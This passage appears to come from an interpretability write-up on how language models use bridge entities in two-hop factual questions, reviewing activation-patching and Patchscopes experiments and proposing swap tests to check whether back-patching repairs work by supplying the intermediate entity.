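Ye and colleagues also found that a decodable bridge entity isn't always usable. Early in training, a logit lens at layer 5 could decode the entity in 92% of cases for facts that had also appeared in two-hop training questions, but swaps almost never worked at that stage. So even if Patchscopes decodes Lennon from a state that repairs an answer, the repair may not have worked by supplying him.

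Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on pretrained models, at the last position. In the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located ...", they replaced the representation of France with one of China and checked whether the answer became "Renminbi". These swaps succeeded in 85% of cases in LLaMA 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B. When they instead replaced the second relation, so that the model should name France's capital, the swaps succeeded in about 56% and 55% of cases, respectively.

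These results are good evidence that pretrained models can use a bridge entity at the last position. But a late state from a question about China's currency could already contain "Renminbi", in which case the patch would only be copying in the answer. The test was also meant to establish how models normally answer two-hop questions. For questions the model got wrong, Yao and colleagues patched only states from the same question.

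No published study appears to have swapped the bridge entity in failures that back-patching had repaired. Shi's experiment on models fine-tuned with changed facts comes close: patching in the right country raised accuracy far more than patching in an unrelated one. However, the patched hidden state came from the country's name rather than from the failed run, and the accuracy figures don't show whether patching in an unrelated country made the model name that country's head of state.

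The chain-of-thought Patchscope would be the easiest repair to test this way. Its first run never mentions a chief executive, so the copied state is unlikely to contain the answer. For the query about the company that created Visual Basic Script, the experimenter could insert the state for "the company that created the iPhone" instead. If the repair supplies a bridge entity, Vicuna should answer "Tim Cook", who was Apple's chief executive when Vicuna was trained.

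A swap can also fail for reasons unrelated to how the repair works. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) tested arithmetic word problems in which the intermediate value is a running total. Inserting a different total while holding the answer fixed had the predicted effect in only 0.3% of cases. The model may not use the total, or the answer, which was already clearly readable by that stage, may have overridden the inserted value. Erasing the answer first would not reliably distinguish these explanations, because in a related test the erasure alone changed the output digit in about 68% of cases.

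*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) avoided part of this problem by taking states from questions that differed in only one entity along the chain. For the Imagine question, the source question could lead to Yoko Ono through her son Sean instead of her husband, John Lennon. If copying a state from that question repaired the answer, the patch could not have worked by supplying Lennon.

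The experimenter could also insert the new entity before the answer forms, but there are few layers in which to do this at the last position. In LLaMA 3 8B's failures, Biran and colleagues decoded the answer there only about two layers after the bridge entity on average, and in LLaMA 2 13B's failures they decoded the answer before the bridge entity. Swapping at t1 would give the experimenter more layers to work with, provided that the model hasn't already worked out the answer at "Imagine".
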